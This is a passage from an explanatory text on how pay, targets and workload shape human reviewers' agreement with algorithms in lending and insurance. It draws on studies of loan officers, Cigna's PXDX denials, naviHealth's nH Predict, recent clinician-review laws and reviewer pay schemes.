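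Officers had good reason to try again. A bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week. In January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the officers' sales targets.

That change makes the officers' motive easier to see. An application with a first rating of 12 passed in 2008 and failed in 2009. After the change, officers put such applications through the scorecard 0.83 more times on average. For ratings from 1 to 11, which passed in both periods, the number of attempts hardly changed. Officers also made more attempts when they had closed few loans in the previous months.

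Some of these attempts must have been honest corrections of typing errors or of debts the customer had already paid off. But Berg and colleagues found that among loans that ended exactly on the cut-off before 2009, 12.15 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.09 percent of those with one or two. After the change, the figures were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. If all the attempts had been honest corrections, loans with the same final rating would have performed alike, however many attempts they had taken. Away from the cut-off, where an officer had little to gain from a better rating, the number of attempts made no significant difference.

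Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had made the rating attempts in quick succession, and when the officer had lowered a customer's debts or expenses. An officer could reduce debts by leaving some out, whereas raising income or assets would have required documents. The first rating predicted default, but the later improvement did not. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, also reports that officers with volume incentives manipulate ratings even when the ratings are based on supposedly objective data.

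A rule against overrides therefore doesn't abolish discretion, because whoever enters the facts can still steer the result unseen. At this bank, the official records kept only the last attempt. The researchers could see the earlier ones because one risk management system had stored them all. The officers generally didn't know this, and the bank had rarely used the data. An override is at least recorded as a named person's decision, whereas a false debt figure makes a doubtful loan look like an ordinary approval.

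Manipulation can also serve a good cause. An adviser who can't override a red light could enter the couple's severance pay as a monthly salary. The light turns green, and if the pension is large enough, the couple get a loan they can afford. But the bank's file now wrongly shows that the man has a job. The bank can't learn from the case that its form lacks a field, and a colleague who later relies on the file will be misled. The officer with the vanishing debts used the same method, so a bank that tolerates it for the couple has no clear ground for forbidding it to the officer.

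The study has more evidence on sales than on retention. Officers made fewer attempts for people who already had an account or a loan with the bank. Berg and colleagues attribute this to the scorecard, which relied more on account data in those cases, and officers couldn't alter that data. Officers may have been just as willing to help existing customers as new ones, but less able to do so.

### Clients whose ratings hardly move

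A reviewer's wish to keep customers should be easier to detect when the reviewer assesses the same clients repeatedly. *Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector* (Schaller, 2013) includes a study, written with Brown, Westerfeld and Heusler, of how loan officers at nine regional Swiss banks rated 3,756 small businesses between 2006 and 2011. All nine banks used the same scorecard, which calculated a score from financial ratios, past defaults and the firm's age. The officer also answered seven questions about the firm and its industry, and the scorecard combined these answers with the score to give a rating from 1 (worst) to 8. The officer could then override this rating but had to give a reason.

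The study compares each firm's first two ratings. New financial data alone would have lowered the ratings of 24 percent of the firms and raised those of 25 percent. The officers reversed nearly one in five of these changes, either by answering the seven questions differently or by overriding the result. They seemed to be trying to control the rating itself. Among firms whose scores had moved by similar small amounts, officers were 16 to 31 percent more likely to offset the movement if it would have changed the firm's rating class.

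Several motives could produce such steady ratings, and each should leave different evidence. The officers may have known from soft information that a bad year was temporary. They may have been insuring clients against sudden changes in their interest rates, as part of an unwritten bargain with the bank. They may have wanted to keep clients who would leave if their loans became more expensive. Or they may have disliked telling clients about a new price.

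| Motive | What officers should do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Offset changes that later turn out to be temporary | Offset lasting changes about as often |
| Insurance | Offset most where the interest rate would move most | Offset more at banks that tie interest to ratings, but within a bank no more for the largest interest changes |
| Retention | Offset downgrades and let upgrades through | Offset both about equally |
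| Avoiding talk about prices | Offset changes in either direction wherever ratings affect interest | Largely this |

Soft information explains these results poorly. About 46 percent of the changes that the researchers could follow up were temporary, so officers with real insight had many chances to show it. In an earlier version, *Information or Insurance?* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2012), the researchers favoured insurance as the explanation because officers were more likely to steady a rating when it affected the interest rate. The later analysis found this pattern only between banks, not within them, and Schaller and his co-authors now think it more likely that officers were reluctant to announce price changes.

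The researchers did not study retention directly, so the table's entry for it is an inference. Their variables cover ratings, firm size, the officer's experience and each bank's pricing, but not whether a client left or threatened to. The equal treatment of upgrades is evidence against a simple wish to please clients, since a firm whose accounts have improved would welcome a lower rate and might go elsewhere to get it. But a bank can also profit from a loyal client who doesn't compare prices. If an officer cancels an upgrade, the firm may go on paying a higher rate than its accounts justify, and the bank keeps the client and the margin. The officer's silence then costs the client money, even though no one has approved a bad loan.

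Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that officers inflated small businesses' ratings when a colleague had to approve them. Schaller's dissertation adds that experienced officers did this more, as did officers whom approvers had often corrected, and that the extra control didn't make the ratings more efficient. The officers apparently behaved like sellers who expect the buyer to haggle. The approver then no longer receives the officer's honest opinion and has to guess how much to lower the rating. An officer who gives frank ratings puts clients at a disadvantage against the clients of colleagues who inflate theirs.

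### Evidence on valuable clients

Credit rating agencies show more closely how a firm treats clients it doesn't want to lose, because the companies they assess pay them. Some of these companies have loans whose interest rate rises when their rating falls. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines $900 billion of such loans. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, find that agencies are less likely to downgrade these companies, and slower to do so, when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. The effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. The researchers rule out the explanations that companies of a certain kind choose such loans, that companies change their debts in time, or that they hide information.

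Here the agency and its client both gain from a rating that is too high, and the lenders lose. The banks that make the loans seem to know this, since they charge for the conflict of interest and more often sell the loans where it is greatest. Later buyers don't fully account for it in the price, so part of the cost falls on investors who had no say in the rating.

The finding about the most profitable clients is what one would expect if agencies wanted to retain them, but that motive is inferred from who benefited. The agencies' work is also very different from that of a bank's front-desk staff. They rate companies rather than consumers, and the study doesn't cover reviewers who see an algorithm's output.

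Within lending, the trade credit experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to addressing customer retention, because the extra late payments came from buyers whom competing suppliers could easily lure away. Staff may have been generous to keep these accounts rather than to win new orders, but overdue credit looks the same in both cases. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need to know which customers had threatened to leave, what they were worth to the firm, and whether reviewers treated them differently from equally risky customers who had no alternative supplier.

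### Where the firm doesn't share the damage

A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, which somewhat limits how generous it will be. Other businesses face different limits, so the same calculation leads to different results for them. The next two examples are invented and based only on incentives.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends rejecting a €300 claim for water damage because the policy doesn't clearly cover it. The reviewer sees that the customer holds three other policies and pays the claim as a gesture of goodwill. If the customer would otherwise have left, and the insurer expects to earn more than €300 from the other policies, both sides gain. A second customer with the same damage but only one policy loses out, because the reviewer rejects that claim. The incentive to retain customers therefore leads the reviewer to decide similar cases differently. The reviewer would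 have no reason to think paying the first claim was a mistake, since the insurer, the first customer and the reviewer are all content with it.

Suppose a gambling company's software flags customers who seem to be losing control of their betting, and an employee decides whether to restrict each account. A flagged customer brings in €600 a year whether or not the gambling harms them, and the harm costs the company nothing, so it profits from leaving the account open at any level of risk. With a penalty of €4,000 for each harmed customer, leaving the account open would be profitable only if the risk of harm were below 600 / 4,000, or 15 percent, the same limit as for the reviewer who adds €200 for keeping a borrower. That assumes the regulator discovers every case. If it discovers one in ten, the penalty has to be €40,000 to have the same effect.

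The customer's wishes are no safeguard in that example. The couple with the severance pay want a loan and can explain why they should have it. A flagged gambler may also want to keep the account open, and may threaten to move to a competitor if the employee restricts it. An employee who gives in can call the decision a favourable override, keep a high-spending customer and avoid a complaint.

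## How cost and speed targets suppress disagreement

An insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps the money unless the customer appeals or leaves, whereas a bank that refuses a sound loan loses the interest. If customers can't easily leave, or cost more than they bring in, the insurer isn't worried enough about losing them to make its reviewers generous. It then gains when reviewers confirm refusals, and saves on wages when they do so quickly.

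American health insurance often meets these conditions. Many people are insured through an employer, so they can't easily switch companies. People over 65 can join Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide coverage in place of the public Medicare programme. That amount doesn't rise with each extra day a member spends in a nursing home. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650, against $1,907 for 30 days of home care visits.

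Cost and speed targets discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an algorithm, even though the firm can truthfully say that a qualified person makes every decision. The algorithm's output sets a default, such as a refusal or a date on which payment will end. A caseload or a count of completed cases limits the time for each person, and confirming the default is faster than investigating it. A reviewer who departs from the default also has to defend that choice to a manager, so reviewers need stronger grounds before they will risk blame for disagreeing.

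### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

At the insurer Cigna, a default of denial and the speed of sign-off were enough to suppress disagreement with the software. The investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of a Cigna system called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks claims against a fixed list of the illnesses for which Cigna will cover each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match, the software turns the claim down and a company doctor signs the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 took ten seconds.

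Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of the claims. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. ProPublica reports no penalty for slow doctors, but a penalty would hardly have mattered, because reviewers who don't open the file have no basis for disagreeing with the algorithm.

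Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, explained that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many of the cheaper claims. Suppose an insurer receives ten claims for $200 each, six of them unjustified, and each review costs $300. The insurer would lose $100 by reviewing and refusing a claim instead of paying it, so it pays all ten. If a refusal costs only a few cents, the insurer can refuse all ten, including the four it should have paid.

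In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year as a result and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. In the presentation that gave these estimates, Cigna acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but it still added the test. It also estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

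Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that nobody was denied care, because the reviews happen after treatment. Muney said the list only identifies claims that Cigna has a right to refuse. He may be right about most of them, but no published figure shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

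One mistaken denial shows what the patient's file could have added. Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who read the records found it justified.

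### Within one percent of the prediction

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed rehabilitation after hospital stays for insurers including Humana and UnitedHealth's own insurance arm. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will stay in a nursing home. The company has not published the model's details or a study of its accuracy. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the tool, follows the patient's progress, and either asks for more days or recommends ending payment. A company physician makes the final decision.

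Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained documents showing how naviHealth measured its case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the company's tool predicted, and in 2023 within less than 1 percent. The company applied the target to the total across patients. Under the 2023 target, if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

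That leaves very little room for overrides. One case manager had 27 patients, and the tool predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days and the margin under five days. A nursing home association described a patient whom the tool expected to leave after 13.2 days, although a doctor had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would use more than three times the margin, and the case manager could make up the difference only if other patients left earlier than predicted. In effect, the target limits the total number of days a case manager can add across all patients, who don't know that the limit exists.

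A case manager could also miss the target by bad luck. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days, which is 9 percent of the predicted total. A manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed the 1 percent limit about 46 percent of the time, and the old 3 percent limit about 37 percent of the time. For 100,000 patients, the same variation would be only about 0.15 percent of the total, so a 1 percent limit would be a reasonable check on whether the predictions are right overall.

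A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that the company didn't apply it to the care of individual patients. That use would be defensible, but Ross and Herman found the target in one case manager's 2023 performance goals and in a staff presentation that tracked a group of case managers against it each month.

One case manager's list of 27 patients had grown to 40 in one recent week. Each patient required documents, meetings and calls, and the case manager said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Former employees said that supervisors questioned them when a patient stayed past the predicted date and suggested retraining if they repeatedly asked for more days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job as a case manager in 2023 after missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target.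 She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so it is unclear how much the target contributed to her dismissal.

One training document told case managers that when a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should mention the tool's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That is a good question if the answer can change the decision, because it invites soft information. NaviHealth said it wanted to get evidence from the nursing homes. In 2021, however, case managers complained that company physicians had ended payment for patients whose need for intravenous antibiotics was clearly recorded. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document.

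Having two reviewers didn't necessarily help. Lynch and two other former case managers said the physicians refused most requests for extra days. A case manager who expects a refusal may stop asking, and the physician then receives a file with no objections in it.

Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed. In principle, this could have offset the pressure to follow the tool, since a wrong decision to end payment would count against the case manager too. But Lynch understood that her supervisor wanted her to explain the prediction better so that fewer patients would appeal. NaviHealth said it asked patients about their appeals to improve its service.

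The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. Its effect on decisions is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and nobody has counted the days of care that patients lost. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so, and says medical directors decide by Medicare's criteria. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients longer than necessary. Several former employees thought the tool was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

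The target also makes the tool harder to check. If staff arrange for patients to leave on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready. If naviHealth adds those shortened stays to its database, later predictions will reproduce the error.

### More denials and faster reviews

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, to examine prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of care before it begins. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care in rehabilitation facilities and similar institutions rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent, while its refusal rate for all care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. For skilled nursing facilities, its refusal rate rose from 1.4 percent to 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full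 year in which naviHealth handled these requests.

These figures don't measure the effect of the 1 percent target, which applied to how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict didn't decide admissions, although a current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that staff had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. The rise in refusals coincided with several changes at the company, so it can't be attributed to the tool alone.

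One of those changes was a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. In early tests, it led to "faster handle times" and more refusals, according to a committee's minutes from April 2021. The minutes attribute the additional refusals to the new process uncovering evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That is possible, because a tool that directs a nurse to the relevant page can make a review both quicker and better. To test this explanation, someone would have to check a sample of the additional refusals against the full medical records. The committee heard that the results had been "validated", but the subcommittee's account doesn't describe how.

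CVS tested a model designed to approve as many requests as possible and found that it made too many "mistake" approvals, the company's term for approvals of cases it thought should be refused. CVS also calculated that refusing requests for inpatient care had helped save more than $660 million in 2018. An insurer that counts the cost of wrong approvals but not of wrong refusals will tend to adjust its tools and instructions towards refusal, even if nobody intends to harm patients.

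This can also happen without an algorithm. Humana's refusals for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive of these facilities, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed their cost. According to one script for reviewers, the "vast majority" of requests would not meet the criteria. Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, so part of the increase may be a return to normal. The subcommittee had no evidence of how far Humana used automation in these refusals, but the script gave reviewers a default answer, much as an algorithm's prediction would.

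Newer figures suggest that the pressure has not eased. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* cites two recent reports by the health department's inspector general. Humana refused 72 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, against an average of 41 percent at 16 smaller insurers. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 6.3 percent in 2022 to 13.5 percent in June 2024. The inspector general couldn't explain why some insurers refused so much more than others. In their 2026 letters, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked the three companies what they do to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians, with replies due by 28 July.

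### The case against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the families of two deceased members brought a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. A judge let part of it proceed in February 2025. According to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues, the remaining claims are based on the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for those decisions and that the suit has no merit.

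The plaintiffs therefore face much the same question as the drivers who sued Uber, which is whether the employees who signed the decisions actually made them. A physician who read the file but ended payment because of a target would be harder to challenge on this ground than one who never read the file.

Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. On 17 August, in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence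 weeks before expert evidence was due. At that point the motions to certify a class were still to come, and the court had not ruled on whether the tool or the physicians made the decisions.

### An earlier settlement over injury claims

Insurance regulators had dealt with a related problem years before at Allstate, a large American car insurer that used a program called Colossus to value injury claims. An adjuster entered the injuries and treatment, and the program applied its rules to suggest a settlement range. The insurer could tune the program on a selection of past claims. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an investigation by regulators from 45 states, and promised to tune the software more consistently, supervise its use more closely and tell claimants about it. The regulators did not establish that Allstate had systematically underpaid people.

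The incentive to retain customers protects claimants even less here than in health insurance, because the claimant is often someone Allstate's customer injured and not a customer of the company. Colossus also shows that an insurer can build a savings goal into a program's output. If the insurer calibrates the program on low settlements, an adjuster who follows the suggested range will underpay claimants even without a personal target.

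### What clinician-review laws demand

American lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a clinician to make or review each denial. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

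Both laws would rule out signing 50 denials in ten seconds. But neither limits how many cases a clinician may receive in a day, or prohibits targets for speed or for closeness to a prediction. Federal law generally overrides such state rules for Medicare Advantage, so these laws would not have protected naviHealth's Medicare patients. They also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

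Medicare's duty to consider each patient individually long predates these tools. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, which blanket rules could not replace. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the specific person's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), told Ross and Herman that insurers may use a predicted length of stay as an aid but cannot end payment on that basis alone. A clinician must first reassess the patient.

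An insurer could satisfy these requirements and keep the 1 percent target. The case manager would reassess the patient and the physician would sign, but both would know the prediction and how a longer stay would affect the figures. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the individual assessment. Its staff recommended that the committees that insurers must now have to oversee such reviews also write rules against undue influence. Such rules would address the problem more directly, but each insurer would write its own, and the recommendation doesn't mention performance targets.

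Another federal rule, under the Affordable Care Act, bars most employer health plans and private insurers from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing the people who decide claims according to how likely they are to support denials. The rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. It also applies more clearly to a denial quota than to a speed target, because an insurer can say that it rewards completed cases whatever the result. That argument would be weak for PXDX, because former Cigna doctors said the cases on the scorecard were all denials.

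Regulators could enforce a duty of individual review against bulk denials without any medical knowledge. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month of 160 working hours has less than ten seconds for each, even with no other work. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100. If a proper review still costs a few hundred dollars, refusing a nerve test to save $135 would lose money, so the insurer would probably go back to paying for the test.

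The same duty protects nursing home patients much less. When an average stay costs $14,650, an insurer can pay a physician to read the whole file and still save money by ending payment early. The physician's working hours would look normal to a regulator. An unusually high number of stays ending on the predicted date would be better evidence of pressure, but none of these laws requires insurers to report it.

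## Paying and appraising reviewers

Laws that require a clinician or an analyst to read each file still let the employer choose what to reward that person for. The table shows four ways to pay reviewers and how each would lead them to act if they cared only about their own income, effort and reputation.

| Scheme | What a self-interested reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Fixed salary | Gains nothing from either answer, so picks the one that takes least work and attracts least blame |
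| Pay for volume | Approves as many applications as possible, as fast as possible |
| Volume pay with a penalty for defaults | Approves up to a certain risk, and refuses sound applicants who would take long to assess |
| Pay for accuracy on a checked sample | Decides every case the way the checker would |

Most reviewers also want to do the job well, so their pay never fully determines what they do.

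### Jobs with more than one task

Many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a theory of jobs that consist of several tasks. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, because the tests don't measure them.

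A bank can count the files a loan analyst closes, but it can't easily measure the analyst's work on unusual cases. Suppose the analyst spends t₁ hours closing files and t₂ hours on unusual cases, and earns a salary β plus a bonus α for each hour spent closing files. If all hours are equally tiring, the analyst's pay minus the personal cost C of the effort is β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂). Moving an hour from unusual cases to closing files leaves C unchanged and adds α, so even a small bonus gives a self-interested analyst a reason to drop the unusual cases altogether. If α is zero, the analyst has no reason to prefer either task and can divide the day as the bank asks. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, provided that analysts still work reasonably hard without a bonus.

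Suppose an ordinary file takes ten minutes and earns the analyst €3. Finding out about the pension of the couple with the severance pay takes 40 minutes, in which the analyst could have earned €12 from ordinary files. The bank could pay €12 for each such investigation, but it would then have to distinguish real investigations from files that someone had left open for 40 minutes.

The New England loan officers who earned a bonus for volume and speed processed applications about a third faster, according to Agarwal and Ben-David. The bonus didn't reward the use of soft information, which apparently suffered.

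Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. In a bank, that would mean a salesperson on commission and an analyst on a salary.

Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, apply this kind of reasoning to loan officers who must both find borrowers and report the soft information they learn about them. A bonus for new loans encourages officers to find borrowers, but also to withhold bad news about them. In the model, stronger competition between banks makes finding borrowers more important, which worsens the conflict and leads banks to lower their lending standards. Banks may also stop using soft information and make their officers salespeople with steep bonuses for loan volume. Heider and Inderst treat the resulting excess lending as the bank's best response to a conflict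 it can't remove, so a bank wouldn't necessarily correct it even if it were pointed out.

Inderst (2008) is more optimistic about volume pay, and argues in an earlier model, *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending*, that credit scoring lets a bank reward volume strongly without harming the quality of its approvals. The European bank that Berg and colleagues studied is a counterexample, because its officers kept changing the figures until the loan passed the scorecard. Even a scorecard that nobody could manipulate would not help the couple, because their application depends on a fact it doesn't include. A bank that wants its reviewers to notice such facts should not pay them by volume.

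### Taking back the bonus

A bank that insists on a volume bonus can reclaim money from the officer when a loan defaults. Suppose an officer earns €20 for each approval and repays an amount k if the borrower defaults. If the risk of default is p, the officer expects to gain 20 − kp, which is positive when p is below 20/k. When k is €200, the limit is 10 percent. A bank that earns €400 on a repaid loan and loses €3,600 on a default breaks even at the same risk, so the officer wants to approve exactly the loans that are profitable for the bank.

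This agreement no longer holds if defaults come late. If the bank settles the bonus after a year, and only half of all defaults have happened by then, the expected penalty halves and the officer's limit rises to 20 percent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the officer will have left before a default is discovered, the limit rises to 25 percent. The bank could bring it back to 10 percent by raising k to €500. But an officer sure to stay would then stop at 8 percent, while one about to leave would have no reason to stop at all. A single default would also cancel the bonus from 25 approvals, and few employees could afford several defaults in a bad year.

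The penalty doesn't cover wrongful refusals either. Suppose the pension letter would lower the couple's risk to 5 percent. Approving them would then be worth €10 to the officer, which may not justify 40 minutes of work, and refusing them without reading the letter carries no penalty.

The bank could add a charge m for refusing someone who would have repaid. The officer would then approve whenever p is below (20 + m) / (k + m). If m is €20 and k is still €200, the limit rises to 18 percent, and the bank has to raise k to €380 to bring it back to 10 percent. With those amounts, the right decision on the couple is worth €20 to the officer instead of €10. But someone would have to re-examine a refusal before the bank could apply the charge.

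A penalty based on the bank's losses also protects only the bank. A bank that recovers nearly all its money through harsh collection would set k low, even if default badly hurts its customers.

### Three schemes in an Indian experiment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested how pay affects loan officers' decisions. They recruited just over 200 officers from Indian banks, half of whom had at least ten years' experience, and had them judge real applications for small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four good loans, one bad loan and one application the lender had refused. The officers didn't know this mix. They had no algorithm to help them and couldn't interview anyone. They rated each applicant on 15 criteria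 but could decide against their own ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each officer in each session. The table gives the payments in rupees (Rs) and the average results for sessions with immediate payment.

| Item | Weak bonus | Bonus with penalty | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, borrower repays | Rs 20 | Rs 50 | Rs 20 |
| Approved, borrower defaults | Rs 0 | −Rs 100 | Rs 20 |
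| Refused | Rs 10 | Rs 0 | Rs 0 |
| Risk up to which approval pays | 50% | 33% | Any |
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| All decisions correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Lender's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

The schemes pay very differently for good judgement. The following figures count the application the lender refused as a bad one. Under the weak bonus, an officer who approved all six files would earn Rs 80, and one who judged all six correctly would earn Rs 100. Under the bonus with a penalty, approving all six would earn nothing and judging them all correctly would earn Rs 200. Under volume pay, the officer who approved everything would earn Rs 120, and the one who judged every file correctly would earn Rs 80.

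Officers worked harder when they faced the penalty. They opened about 0.4 more sections of each file than under the weak bonus, from an average of about five. In sessions where they had to pay for most sections out of an allowance, they spent roughly 40 to 60 percent more on information under the penalty. Volume pay did not measurably reduce effort overall, although the study's conclusion states that it did. The clearest drop was among officers at private banks, who otherwise studied the files more thoroughly than officers at public banks.

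Paying officers Rs 20 per approval raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points. They still refused about one application in six, and Cole and colleagues think they did so to protect their reputations or careers. The penalty reduced the approval rate by less than 4 percentage points.

*Loan quality.* With the penalty, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the weak bonus. Adjusting for the individual officer and file reduced the difference to 6 points, which could be due to chance. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176 with the penalty. Volume pay had no clear effect on profit per loan across all sessions, but lowered it by $166 in sessions where officers paid for information.

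The share of correct decisions was almost the same under all three schemes. Pay mainly changed which mistakes the officers made. With the penalty, they caught more bad loans and turned away slightly more good ones, and with volume pay they did the opposite. The lender gains from the penalty because a default costs it more than a missed loan, but applicants it wrongly refuses don't benefit. The experiment also can't show what the penalty alone did, because that scheme also paid more for good loans and nothing for refusals.

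Cole and colleagues could pay officers straight away only because the loans were old and their outcomes already known. When they delayed the payment by three months, the extra effort officers had made under the penalty disappeared. A real bank would have to wait longer. In the lender's data, more than 90 percent of defaults came in the first five months, and a couple living on a pension may run into trouble years later. Paying officers for volume seemed to do less harm when the payment was delayed. The loss of profit per approved loan fell from $166 to $55, though that difference could be due to chance.

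In another variation, officers received Rs 200 at the start of the session and could lose it through bad approvals. They seemed to read more and approve less, but the differences in effort, approvals and profit were again small enough to be due to chance. Cole and colleagues are more confident in the published abstract that incentives work less well when officers can't lose their own money.

Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. Officers at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45 percent more sections than those at the 25th, whereas Cole and colleagues estimated the effect of moving from the weak bonus to the penalty at 23 percent. A bank might therefore gain more from choosing careful reviewers than from refining their bonus.

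### Appraising a sample of decisions

Paying reviewers for accuracy on a checked sample of their files avoids the long wait to see which loans default. Each month the bank draws some of a reviewer's files, and a specialist judges each application without knowing the original decision. Part of the reviewer's pay depends on how many of the decisions were sound. The results are available within weeks and cover refusals, which default figures don't. Since reviewers don't know which files the bank will draw, they have a reason to take care over all of them.

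When samples are small, scores depend partly on luck. If the specialist checks 20 cases a month, a reviewer who decides 90 percent of cases soundly will score 80 percent or less about one month in eight. Basing pay on a year's results would reduce the effect of luck but bring back some of the delay. Reviewers may also learn to please the specialist. If the specialist would never lend to anyone without a current income, the reviewer will stop asking about pensions. The specialist should therefore judge whether the reviewer found the relevant facts and drew a reasonable conclusion from them, and a second specialist should repeat some of the checks.

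Adding a check to a volume bonus isn't enough. The New England scheme had one, and defaults still rose. The check set only a minimum standard and ignored refusals. Once officers met the standard, their pay depended on volume and speed. Cole and colleagues did not test pay for checked decisions, so the case for it rests mainly on theory.

The sample should include agreements with the algorithm as well as overrides, and the specialist should hold both to the same standard. Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 cases like these, in which the algorithm is wrong 20 times. The first confirms every output and so makes 20 errors. The second makes 20 overrides, of which 15 are right and five are wrong, and so ends up with ten errors (the five wrong overrides and five algorithm errors the reviewer missed). A supervisor who examines only overrides would find no errors by the first reviewer and five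 by the second. An appraisal on that basis would reward the worse reviewer and discourage the better one from disagreeing with the algorithm.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

*Separating sales from credit decisions* follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The bank can give a sales target to the adviser who meets customers and none to the analyst who decides. The German banks already divide the work this way for yellow cases. But separation helps only if the bank also changes what it pays the analyst for. The Indian officers judged loans that sales agents would normally bring in, and they still approved more when Cole and colleagues paid them by volume.

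Separation also leaves the soft information with the person who wants the sale. An adviser with a target will report that the couple's pension starts in ten months, but may not mention that it is small. The analyst should therefore ask for the pension letter and be able to phone the couple. Advisers can supply facts and documents without recommending a decision.

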